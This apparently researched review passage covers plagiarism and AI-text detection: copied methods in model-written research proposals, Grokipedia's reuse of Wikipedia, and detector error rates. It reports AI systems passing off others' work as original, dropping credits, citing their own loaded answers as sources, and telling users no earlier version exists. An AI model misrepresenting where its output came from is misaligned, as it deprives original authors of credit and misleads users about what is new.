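Turnitin and OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies the researchers tested them on. A model could usually recognise a disguised copy when it had both documents, but did much worse when it had to find the source first. GPT-4o's advantage when working from memory probably comes from having written the copies itself. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often these methods would wrongly flag an original one.

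Some copies were only thinly disguised. GPT-4o renamed each part of *LongRecipe*, a paper that describes a cheaper way to train models to handle long texts, but kept its figures, including a cost reduction of more than 85%, an increase from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and a training time of one day on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Claude identified the copy partly from these numbers.

More recent search methods do better. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which six teams searched 100,000 scientific articles for the sources of 200 model-written papers, each of which merged two to four articles. The best system placed 85% of the sources in its first ten results and 96% in its first 100. It searched with one sentence at a time, using both keywords and meaning, which worked better than searching with longer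 passages or the whole paper.

The task was easier than checking a real proposal, because the sources were certain to be in the collection and the organisers had favoured papers that kept recoverable traces of them. A list of ten candidates also doesn't show that anybody copied. Even so, the result weakens the conclusion that software can't find reworded sources. It may now be reasonable for software to suggest candidates and an expert to compare the methods.

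### Newer systems

Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) give the strongest reply so far to Gupta and Pruthi, though they tested much less. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, they argue that simple prompting is the problem, and that systems which work in many steps produce more original ideas. They had six experts rate the novelty of proposals from five such systems from 0 to 5. Proposals from Gemini 3 Pro and a system modelled on Google's Co-Scientist averaged 4.17, and one from OpenAI's Deep Research, using GPT-5.1, averaged 3.83. A system that only criticised and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17.

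Each system supplied one proposal, so a score may reflect a good or bad topic. More importantly, the experts rated how new the ideas seemed without searching for sources. Specialists who assessed the resonance proposal in much the same way missed its copied method. Saraogi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the earlier plagiarism check or automatically compare the proposals with published papers. Their results could mean that newer systems are more original or that they are better at sounding original.

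A convincing test would mix proposals from current models with human-written ones. Experts would search for sources for every proposal, and the sources' authors would check the results. Neither group would know whether a person or a model wrote each proposal.

### When a shared method is plagiarism

Two researchers working on the same problem with the same tools often arrive at the same method independently. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that a model's mathematical result is evidence of reasoning if the training text contains nothing similar, and of plagiarism if it contains a near-duplicate, unless the result is common knowledge. Outsiders can rarely check, since most commercial models' training text is private.

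Mossel also describes how a result's original author can go uncredited without anybody lying. A model produces the result and, when the user asks, reports that a search found no earlier version. The user concludes that the result is new and publishes it.

The training-text test is useful but too simple. A near-duplicate makes copying possible but does not prove it, because a model's training text is so large that many sensible ideas will closely resemble something in it. The absence of a near-duplicate doesn't rule out borrowing either, since a model can combine parts of several papers. A hidden source is also more plausible for an obscure lemma, which may well sit unnoticed in an old paper, than for a solution to a famous open problem, which specialists would probably know about.

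Whether a writer took an idea is a separate question from whether somebody else deserves credit for it. A researcher who independently reinvents a published method has not plagiarised it, but should cite the earlier paper on learning of it. Until then, the earlier author lacks credit and readers are misled about what is new, whatever caused the omission. The same applies when a model proposes a method that has already been published. Correcting the omission requires finding the earlier paper, but not reconstructing how the model learned.

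The best evidence that a model took an idea is a match in details that the problem did not require. Any method for handling long texts has to deal with word positions, but there is no reason to expect two independent methods to have the same reported savings on the same hardware. Likewise, many novels have an orphan who goes to a new school, but few have the same five characters.

By that standard, another confirmed case is less clear than the resonance proposal. "DualDiff", a paper by The AI Scientist, used learned weights to combine two networks that generate data by removing noise. An expert matched it to an earlier paper, *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, and that paper's authors agreed. Combining networks with learned weights is common in machine learning, so its use in both papers is weak evidence of copying. The case depends more on a second match between the penalties the two papers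 used to guide training.

Publication dates could also help to measure convergence. Aerni's team used them to separate memorisation from stock phrasing in news stories. Gupta and Pruthi asked their experts to record separately any close match with a paper published after Claude's training cutoff. If Claude had not found these papers through a search tool, counting them would give an estimate of how often it arrives at a method that people later publish independently. If papers from after the cutoff matched nearly as often as earlier ones, most of the resemblance would be convergence.

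The researchers' two top scores also raise different problems. A score of 4 describes a document that combines parts of two or three earlier methods, as much respectable research does. Adding citations could make such a document an acceptable synthesis if the combination achieves something the parts do not. A score of 5 describes somebody else's method under new names. Citing the source would credit the original author but also show that the proposal contained nothing new.

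## How models write from sources they are given

A chatbot that summarises a report, or answers a question from pages a search tool has fetched, is like a student writing with the book open. This kind of reuse is the easiest to study because researchers know the source and can compare the output with it, as the Citation Project's coders did with student papers. Even a five-word match is then informative, as it was in Roig's experiments.

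Even when the source is known, a model may also draw on others. Sun (2024), in *Exploring Human-Generative AI Interaction in L2 Learners’ Source Use Practices*, tried ExplainPaper, a tool that explains passages from academic papers, on a sentence about how writing varies with its social context. The explanation listed the same kinds of writing as the paper ("sales letters, research articles, or reports") and then described social factors that were not in the surrounding text. A reader without the paper could not tell which parts came from it and which the model had added, a fault that Pecorari called opaque.

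### Overlap, compression and citation support

One way to measure borrowed wording is to count the n-grams in a summary that don't occur in its source. *Not too long do read* (2025) applied this measure to very short summaries of scientific abstracts, some by language models and some by researchers. The researchers used more new wording than any model tested, and Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed especially close to the abstracts. Technical terms with no substitute can't explain the gap, because the researchers had to use them too.

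*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) measures copying by averaging the overlap in single words, 3-grams and 5-grams. Key facts, which are short statements drawn from a document, scored 0.60 on average, where 1 means that every run of words comes from the document. That is high, but key facts are supposed to repeat the document, so the score is a better guide to what extraction looks like than to how models summarise.

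The usual measure of compression, given in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), divides the length of the original by the length of the summary. A ratio of 2 means the summary is half as long, which is the least compression the Citation Project would accept in a summary. A ratio below 1 means the summary is longer than the original. The table gives these measures for four versions of Marsh's passage about bakeries.

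| Version | Compression ratio | Words not in Marsh | Average n-gram overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwriting | 1.05 | 32% | 0.29 |
| Patchwriting by synonym | 1.00 | 95% | 0.02 |
| Paraphrase | 0.83 | 83% | 0.06 |
| Summary | 2.56 | 88% | 0.04 |

The ordinary patchwritten version scores 0.29 because it shares with Marsh 13 of its 19 words, 3 of its 17 three-word sequences and no five-word sequences. The synonym version again looks the most original, even though the source is known.

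Checking citations means opening the page cited for each claim and deciding whether it supports the claim. Measuring text overlap can't replace this check, since a sentence may copy one page exactly and cite another.

### Grokipedia beside Wikipedia

The largest comparisons of a model's output with a known source concern Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, produces the articles. According to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", so by his account Grok was given Wikipedia as a source.

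Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, took the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia. They downloaded both versions in November 2025 and scored each pair on eight measures of similarity. The table shows four of the average scores from the study's preprint, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025). A score of 1 means that the articles are identical on that measure.

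| Measure | What it compares | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-gram overlap | Runs of three words | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Single-word overlap | Vocabulary | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| TF-IDF similarity | Vocabulary, with extra weight for words that are rare in other articles | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Semantic similarity | Meaning, which a model converts into numbers | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The 3-gram scores range from 0.005 to 1, and their standard deviation is larger than their average because the pairs fall into two clusters, one of close copies and one of articles that share little wording. Mohammadi and Yasseri therefore combined the eight measures into a single score, which accounted for 94% of the variation, and used it to split the pairs into two groups.

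| | Highly similar pairs | Highly different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 6,089 (34%) | 11,701 (66%) |
| Average length on Wikipedia | 5,062 words | 6,915 words |
| Average length on Grokipedia | 5,125 words | 8,983 words |
| Compression ratio, from the average lengths | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| References per 1,000 words on Wikipedia | 34 | 35 |
| References per 1,000 words on Grokipedia | 21 | 21 |

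Grok did not summarise the articles in either group. It kept the similar ones at the same length and made the different ones about 30% longer and harder to read. Students also seldom summarised, but they were writing from single sentences, while Grok had whole articles.

Mohammadi and Yasseri attribute the shortage of references mainly to the articles that Grok rewrote. But in their own figures, the close copies have much the same shortage, with 38% fewer references per 1,000 words than the Wikipedia articles they follow. A few articles with very dense references probably raise Wikipedia's average. Still, the figures suggest that Grok often kept the sentences and dropped the references, which makes the claims harder to check and takes credit away from the reporters and scholars Wikipedia's editors cited.

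The most-edited articles tend to be about prominent and disputed subjects, so they may not represent the rest of the encyclopedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, avoided this problem by collecting 883,858 articles, 99.8% of Grokipedia, within three days of its launch. They split each article into overlapping 250-token passages and compared the meaning of each passage with that of the closest passage in the Wikipedia article. Similarity was highest in the introductions and fell steadily towards the end. An introduction has to cover the same basic facts whoever writes it, so some of this pattern would appear without any copying.

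Grok's articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial had an average similarity of 0.73 to the Wikipedia versions, against 0.82 for its other articles. Grok was more likely to rewrite articles that Wikipedia rates highly and to leave short or unfinished ones nearly unchanged.

### How much two encyclopedias would share anyway

These scores need a baseline, because any two articles about the same town will share names, dates and stock phrases. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) provide one in *LLMpedia*, for which they had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory, without access to Wikipedia or the web. They compared these articles and Grokipedia's with Wikipedia's on 1,000 heavily edited topics.

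| Similarity to Wikipedia | Written from memory | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 3-gram overlap | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| 2-gram overlap | 0.090 | 0.200 |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0.256 | 0.493 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.773 | 0.811 |

Grokipedia's articles had three times the 3-gram overlap of articles written from memory but only slightly higher semantic similarity. Semantic similarity is therefore weak evidence of whether a writer had the source open, and shared wording is much stronger evidence. Triedman and Mantzarlis's similarity score of 0.73 for controversial articles could mostly reflect the shared subject, though it isn't directly comparable because they used a different model to compare meanings.

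The GPT-5-mini articles are an imperfect baseline because GPT-5-mini is a different model from Grok, its articles averaged about 2,000 words against Grokipedia's 7,400, and it had probably learned from Wikipedia during training. Grokipedia's 3-gram overlap in this test is far below the 0.37 in the larger study. The sample may explain part of the difference, since Grok rewrote prominent articles more heavily. The timing may also contribute, since Saeed and Razniewski ran their tests in early 2026, after xAI had updated Grokipedia.

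Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared 1,394 articles about politicians and found that their average length fell from about 15,500 words in Grokipedia 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. The large studies describe Grokipedia at its launch, so their figures may not hold for later versions.

### Credit and the licence

Wikipedia allows anyone to reuse its text under a Creative Commons licence, as long as they credit it and share the result on the same terms. Grokipedia may therefore copy an article word for word if it meets those conditions. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 56% of its articles ended with a notice containing the words "adapted from Wikipedia" and the name of the licence. Those articles had an average similarity of 0.90 to Wikipedia's, compared with 0.77 for the rest. The articles with the notice also had a public log of Grok's changes, which most people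 who adapt Wikipedia articles don't provide.

The notice was sometimes missing where it should have appeared. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station, in India, had no notice, although its opening matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", which two independent writers are unlikely to share. The article on Sono Sachiko, a member of the Japanese imperial family, also copied Wikipedia exactly but had the notice.

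Citation Project coders would call the Sachiko passage unmarked copying, but they would not code the uncredited power station passage, which is the one that breaks the licence. A standard for models would need to cover credit as well as wording.

People also disagree about how visible the credit should be. Plagiarism Today's *Grokipedia* (2025) criticises the notice for being in tiny text at the very bottom of the page, below the other citations. Triedman and Mantzarlis found only 445 citations to Wikipedia and its sister sites in the whole encyclopedia, about one citation in 100,000, so a reader who checks the citation beside a sentence will hardly ever learn that the sentence came from Wikipedia. Triedman is a part-time contractor for a Wikimedia business, which is a reason for some caution, but the team published its data so others can check the counts.

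Later versions of Grokipedia may credit Wikipedia less. Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026), in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, compared 1,387 articles on US and German cities before and after the November 2025 update. Before the update, 174 of the articles had the notice crediting Wikipedia, and afterwards none did. Those 174 articles moved further from Wikipedia in meaning than the articles that had never had the notice, which suggests that Grok replaced them with newly written articles.

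If so, dropping the notice may have been reasonable for some of them. But the city articles as a whole became closer to Wikipedia after the update. Batzdorfer and Tölkes can't tell whether xAI removed the notices because Grok had rewritten the articles or as a separate decision. Because they measured meaning rather than wording, they also can't tell how many of the new articles still needed a credit.

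### Whether the citations support the text

Journalists at PolitiFact compared a selection of Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia's and found some that were almost identical except for wrong or missing references. They found that Grokipedia's new material lacked references, made misleading or opinionated claims, or cited pages that did not support it. They did not report how often these faults occurred.

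Saeed and Razniewski do give rates for a related question, how often Wikipedia supports an article's claims. A model extracted up to ten factual claims from each article, then judged whether the Wikipedia page on the same subject supported each claim, contradicted it or did not settle it. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims from Grokipedia and contradicted 1.8%. For the articles written from memory, it supported 86.0% and contradicted 0.8%. Following Wikipedia's wording more closely did not make Grokipedia more accurate by this test. However, the test does not cover the article's citations, so a true claim with a useless citation counts as a success.

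A citation can also support a sentence when the source is unreliable. Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, has a sentence about a food contamination scandal that cites a conversation with Grok on the social network X. Triedman and Mantzarlis traced that conversation, in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok's answer contains the claim, so the citation supports the sentence, but the source is the same model answering a loaded question. They found 1,050 citations to shared conversations with Grok. Anyone checking whether citations support their sentences therefore also has to check whether the sources are reliable.

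### Complaints from writers

Authors may object to how their work is used even when it is cited correctly. Tedium (2025), an online newsletter, criticized a Grokipedia article that rested on a single Tedium piece and cited it more than three dozen times. Tedium's text is under ordinary copyright, and its writer earns money by licensing it to other publications. The citations let readers trace the claims, but an article built on one source isn't a synthesis, and people may read it instead of the original. News publishers have raised similar objections in lawsuits over AI summaries.

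In another case, the writer who used the tool lost his job over it. In January 2026, the New York Times published a review by the freelance writer Alex Preston of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. A reader noticed that it resembled Christobel Kent's review of the same book in the Guardian the previous August. FlowingData (2026) quotes some of the shared wording:

| Guardian | New York Times |
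|---|---|
| "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" | "lazy, Machiavellian Stefano" |
| "a song of love to a country of contradictions" | "a love song to a country of contradictions" |

The second pair fits Howard's definition of patchwriting almost perfectly, since only the order of a few words has changed. The unbroken match is about 30 characters long, so a search with a 50-character minimum would have missed it.

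In a statement that Schaub reported for Kirkus Reviews, Preston said he had run an AI tool on a draft he had already written and had "failed to identify and remove overlapping language" from another review. He apologised to Kent and both newspapers. The Times stopped working with him, and its spokesperson called his use of AI and of another writer's unattributed work "a serious violation", according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*.

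The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer* reports that the tool had gone online and taken the passages from Kent's review, apparently without Preston's knowledge. That is plausible, because the review was only a few months old, so a model was less likely to have learned it in training. Preston was still responsible for what he submitted, but on this account he could not have credited Kent, because he didn't know he was using her work. The tool had the review's address when it fetched the page, so its developer could have made it show a link beside any wording it took.

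## What detection software measures and how often it is wrong

A reader noticed how much Preston's review in the New York Times shared with the one in the Guardian. Universities and journals handle too many papers to rely on readers for this, so many of them use software. Text-matching software finds wording that a document shares with a stored collection. Paraphrase detectors compare the meanings of two passages. AI-text detectors estimate whether a model wrote a text, without looking for a source.

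### How text matching produces a score

A typical text-matching program works in four steps:

1. Break the document into overlapping strings, such as every run of five consecutive words.
2. Look up each string in an index of web pages, published articles and, in some systems, earlier student papers.
3. Join neighbouring matches into passages, highlight them and list possible sources.
4. Divide the number of matched words by the length of the document and report the result as a similarity score.

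As with n-gram counts, the score depends on how long a matching run must be before the software includes it. The table shows the scores that five versions of Marsh's sentence about bakeries would get if the index contained Marsh's article.

| Version | Runs of 3 words or more | Runs of 4 or more | Runs of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked copying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unmarked copying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
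| Patchwriting | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| Patchwriting by synonym | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shared wording again does not distinguish a quotation from an unmarked copy, and it does not detect the version that substitutes synonyms. The ordinary patchwritten version scores anywhere from 0% to 37%, depending on a setting that the person reading the report may not be able to see.

### A test of 15 tools

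In *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) ran the largest independent comparison of its time. They invited 63 vendors and tested 15 tools between late 2018 and late 2019. They made documents in eight languages by copying from Wikipedia, open-access papers, student theses and online articles, then disguised some of the copying by hand. Two or three people read each report and scored it from 0 (the tool found a sentence or less of the copied text) to 5 (it found nearly all of it).

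| How the team used the source | Turnitin | Urkund | Akademia | Best of the 15 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied it | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Paraphrased it | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Translated it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The tools scored modestly on plain copying mostly because they lacked the sources. When the source was Wikipedia, which every vendor can obtain, Urkund scored 5.0 and Turnitin 4.9. They scored only 2.7 and 2.0 on paraphrased Wikipedia text. Most tools failed to detect translated text, and the few matches they found were usually in the list of references. Akademia did best on translation because it was the only tool that analysed meaning.

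Four of the 15 tools also produced reports spoiled by false matches, and none reached the team's top band for finding copied text. These results are old, and several vendors told the team that they had since improved their products. The 2026 competition to find the sources of model-written papers shows that search methods have advanced a great deal. But Turnitin found none of the sources behind the model-written research proposals that experts traced to earlier papers in 2025.

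### Similarity thresholds

Many institutions set rules based on the score. In a 2019 article cited by Jamieson and Howard, Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist who has tested these tools since 2004, describes universities that set an "acceptable" level for each degree and journals that use the score to filter submissions. Even the World Conference on Research Integrity applied a text-overlap threshold of 30% to abstracts submitted in 2019.

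Weber-Wulff (2018), in *Tricky question on academic integrity*, reports that different tools scored the same test document anywhere from zero to over three-quarters. The tools search different collections and count matches differently, so the same essay can fall below a threshold at one university and exceed it at another.

Even a consistent score would not show whether a paper contains improper copying. Three 1,000-word papers with 300 matched words each would all score 30%, even if the first quotes poems in quotation marks, the second copies a page without credit, and the third describes a standard laboratory method in standard phrases and has a long reference list. A fourth paper, patchwritten from start to finish, might score close to 0%.

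Kwon's *Journals' Plagiarism Detectors May Flag Papers in Error* describes a complaint by the behavioural scientist Jean-François Bonnefon that a program had rejected his manuscript. It had highlighted the methods, references and author affiliations, which should resemble those in other papers.

Thresholds can also teach students to patchwrite. *Moral outrage about plagiarism belies our educative failure*, published in Times Higher Education, draws on its writer's time on quality audit panels at ten universities. Eight of the universities told students to get their similarity score below a set percentage before submitting work, and students reworked the highlighted passages until the score fell. The quickest way to do that is to swap in synonyms, which took Marsh's sentence from 100% to zero without any new thought.

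Counting matches by hand also doesn't settle whether a text is plagiarised. The Markup's *Plagiarism detection tools offer a false sense of accuracy* (2024) reports that Claudine Gay's accuser found nearly 50 overlaps between her work and other scholars'. Many scholars, including some she had supposedly plagiarised, said the overlaps were not plagiarism.

Foltýnek and colleagues want vendors to replace the single percentage with the number of matching runs, the length of the longest run, the average run length and the number of apparent synonym swaps. These figures would distinguish Marsh's patchwritten versions from the paraphrase much better than a percentage does, though a person would still have to check for quotation marks and a citation.

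### Comparing meaning instead of wording

A paraphrase detector usually uses a model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures how similar two lists are and classifies the passages as paraphrases if the similarity is above a cutoff. Other detectors are trained on labelled pairs of passages and classify new pairs directly.

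A text-matching score doesn't show whether two sentences make the same claim. Changing "cannot" to "can" in Marsh's sentence would keep 19 of its 20 words, and text-matching software would score it at 95%, but it would make the opposite claim about independent bakers. The good paraphrase makes the same claim as Marsh's sentence but shares only four words with it.

Software can beat people at identifying paraphrased plagiarism. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, compared trained language models with people on this task. On text from Wikipedia, the models were right 89.6% of the time and people 78.4%. On scientific papers, the models were right 66.5% of the time and people 55.7%, which is little better than chance if half of the passages were plagiarised. The two results come from separate experiments, so the subject matter may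 not be the only reason for the drop.

Wahle objects that most research reduces paraphrase to a yes-or-no decision, much as writing researchers object to binary rules on plagiarism. For the thesis, Wahle instead trained models on types of paraphrase, the specific changes that turn one passage into another. These models were better at spotting duplicate questions on Quora than models trained on pairs labeled only yes or no, which is some evidence that finer categories help software too. The plagiarism experiments compared the models only with people, so they don't show how much the finer categories contributed.

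A paraphrase detector looks for passages that keep a source's meaning, and a good paraphrase with a citation does that too. The detector can help somebody find a source, but even with better training it can't determine whether the writer used the source well.

### How AI-text detectors work

One type of AI-text detector measures how predictable a text is. It runs the text through a language model and records the probability the model assigned to each word. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single number. If the model assigned every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A low perplexity means a model could easily have chosen the same words. Some tools also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies across the text.

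The other main type is a classifier, a program that learns from many examples of human and AI writing and gives each new text a score. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers.

Someone has to choose the score above which a detector labels a text AI-written. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that score above this threshold, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI texts that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually raises the false-negative rate.

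A text-matching report names a source that anyone can open. An AI-text detector typically gives a label and a score, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that nobody can check these against evidence. Chatbots can now also judge whether a text is AI-written and give reasons, but the reasons can mislead. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots existed. When it used that argument on texts in which a model had reworded a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

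AI-text detectors also don't measure copying. They would probably classify a page that a student copied from a 1990 textbook as human writing and flag a model's original, fully cited synthesis as machine-written.

### Error rates from 2023 to 2026

The poor reputation of these tools dates largely from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran essays from TOEFL, a test of English for second-language speakers, through popular detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers told ChatGPT to make its own admissions essays more literary, the highest detection rate among the detectors fell from 100% to 13%.

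Commercial detectors have improved a lot since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four models write matching ones. Pangram made almost no errors on either the human or the AI passages. According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 1% or less of the longer human texts but struggled with very short ones. An older open-source classifier, RoBERTa, wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's 2025 summary of the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*.

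Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages by bloggers, short-fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. All three caught nearly every passage that a model wrote from a short prompt. When the model was first given five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of its passages overall, and about a quarter of the scientific ones.

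In the largest and newest of these tests, Desai and colleagues used 9,687 English texts that they trusted to be human-written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them as AI-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, working from a simple prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, though the tests by outsiders had broadly similar results.

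Not every chatbot is this reliable. In the same study, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misjudged about 14% of the fully human texts in a smaller sample.

A tool that makes no mistakes on *n* independent texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. This upper limit is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 0.03% for the 9,687 texts. Well-known published authors wrote Epoch AI's passages, and their prose may be a poor guide to how detectors handle a first-year student's writing.

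Using two detectors helps if they make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and a predictability detector, Binoculars, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both tools flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance if their errors were unrelated. If two tools with unrelated errors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, both would flag only about one human text in 10,000.

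### Text that a model has polished

Error rates on purely human and purely AI text don't cover the most common hard case, a person's own text that a model has reworded. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, using 642 abstracts of published papers. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract, then ran the results through Pangram and GPTZero. The table gives the share flagged among the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, whose originals are too old to have been written or edited with a chatbot.

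| What the model did | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Improved the prose of the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Improved it with the whole article to hand | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Wrote a new abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The detectors were right that a model had chosen much of the wording in the second row, but the researchers supplied the ideas and the first draft. Whether those flags are errors depends on what the rules allow. The prompt asked for more than a grammar check, so students who use a model only to correct their spelling should trigger fewer flags.

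Karr and colleagues then put every version through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewrites text to evade detectors. Afterwards, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram withstood a different humaniser, StealthGPT, so the result depends on the products used. If Karr and colleagues' result holds for students, those who openly use AI to polish their own work are more likely to be flagged than those who disguise a chatbot's work.

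The study also reports that Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, and presents the difference as a sign that Pangram's error rate varies by field. Real AI use seems more likely to explain the difference, because Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from before chatbots.

Researchers don't agree on when an edited text becomes AI text. Desai and colleagues had to leave Pangram out of one comparison because their benchmarks labelled any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, while Pangram applies that label only above a certain amount of editing. In one of the benchmark sets, the model had typically changed only 2% of the words. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) warns that false positives remain a major problem, even for Pangram, when AI text is defined by something other than its origin.

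### Second-language writers

A plausible explanation for the 2023 finding about TOEFL essays is that second-language writers tend to use more common words and simpler sentences, which makes their English more predictable, and the detectors classified predictable text as model-written. Turnitin replied that its own tool showed a significant difference between first- and second-language writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

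Some detectors still do badly. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that second-language researchers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the paper's authors works. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors that use simple measures of predictability flagged nearly every manuscript, while Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two models, flagged almost none.

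Human editing then cut one classifier's false positives from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another detector's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study shows that many free detectors are unreliable on this writing. It does not show that they are biased against such writing, because it had no first-language manuscripts for comparison.

The best evidence against a continuing bias comes from real applications. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to a US master's programme between 2020 and 2025. It flagged virtually none from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and no more from international applicants or those who took English tests than from others. The applicants sought places on a competitive programme and their essays were 250 to 500 words long, so results could differ for weaker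 writers and shorter texts.

The original explanation doesn't hold for every language either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by second-language writers of Czech were less predictable on average than those of native speakers. Together, the newer studies suggest that the bias was specific to certain tools, especially those that relied on predictability in short English texts. A university would need to know which tool it has bought before applying either result.

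### How many flagged writers are innocent

The share of accusations that are wrong can be much higher than a detector's false-positive rate. Suppose 10,000 students each submit an essay, and 1,000 of them had a model write it. A detector that catches 90% of those flags 900. If it also flags 0.5% of the 9,000 honest essays, it flags 45 innocent students, who make up 4.8% of the 945 students flagged.

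The general formula is

innocent share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

where *p* is the share of essays that a model wrote, *f* the false-positive rate and *d* the share of AI essays that the detector catches. The table keeps *d* at 90%.

| Share of essays written by a model | *f* = 0.01% | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% innocent | 35% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 29% |
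| 56% | Under 0.01% | 0.4% | 3.4% |

The three false positive rates are realistic. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged about 0.01% of texts and Originality.ai 4%, and Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* quotes a rate of 0.51% from its competitor Turnitin. The 56% in the last row is the share of applicants in 2025 who, according to Isley and colleagues, submitted at least one essay that was probably AI-written. When the same tool with a 0.5% false positive rate is used in both settings, more than a third of the accused are innocent where cheating is rare, compared with fewer than one in 200 where it is common.

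An honest student who submits 40 essays to a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a student whose style triggers a detector once is likely to trigger it again.

Permitted polishing changes the calculation far more. Suppose that, of 1,000 students, 100 submit text written by a model, 300 have a model polish their own writing and 600 use no AI. At the rates Karr and colleagues found for Pangram, it would flag 97 of the first group, 193 of the second and none of the third. If polishing is allowed, two-thirds of the flagged students followed the rules, even though the detector flagged none of the unaided writing.

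### Vendors' advice and teaching uses

Vendors warn against relying on a score. According to Jamieson and Howard, Turnitin advises users in its guidelines to review the highlighted text carefully to distinguish quotations from uncited copying. Most AI-text detectors have a recommended minimum text length. Outsiders can't always check the vendors' figures. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin claimed a 4% false-positive rate for single sentences but declined to make its tool available for testing. At that rate, the tool would wrongly highlight about two sentences in a human-written essay of 50 sentences.

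Relying on a teacher's instinct instead of detection software would probably be worse. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge essays, about half of them AI-written. Of the essays the staff thought were more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero classified only 67.8% as AI-written. If GPTZero was right, about a third of the staff's suspicions were wrong.

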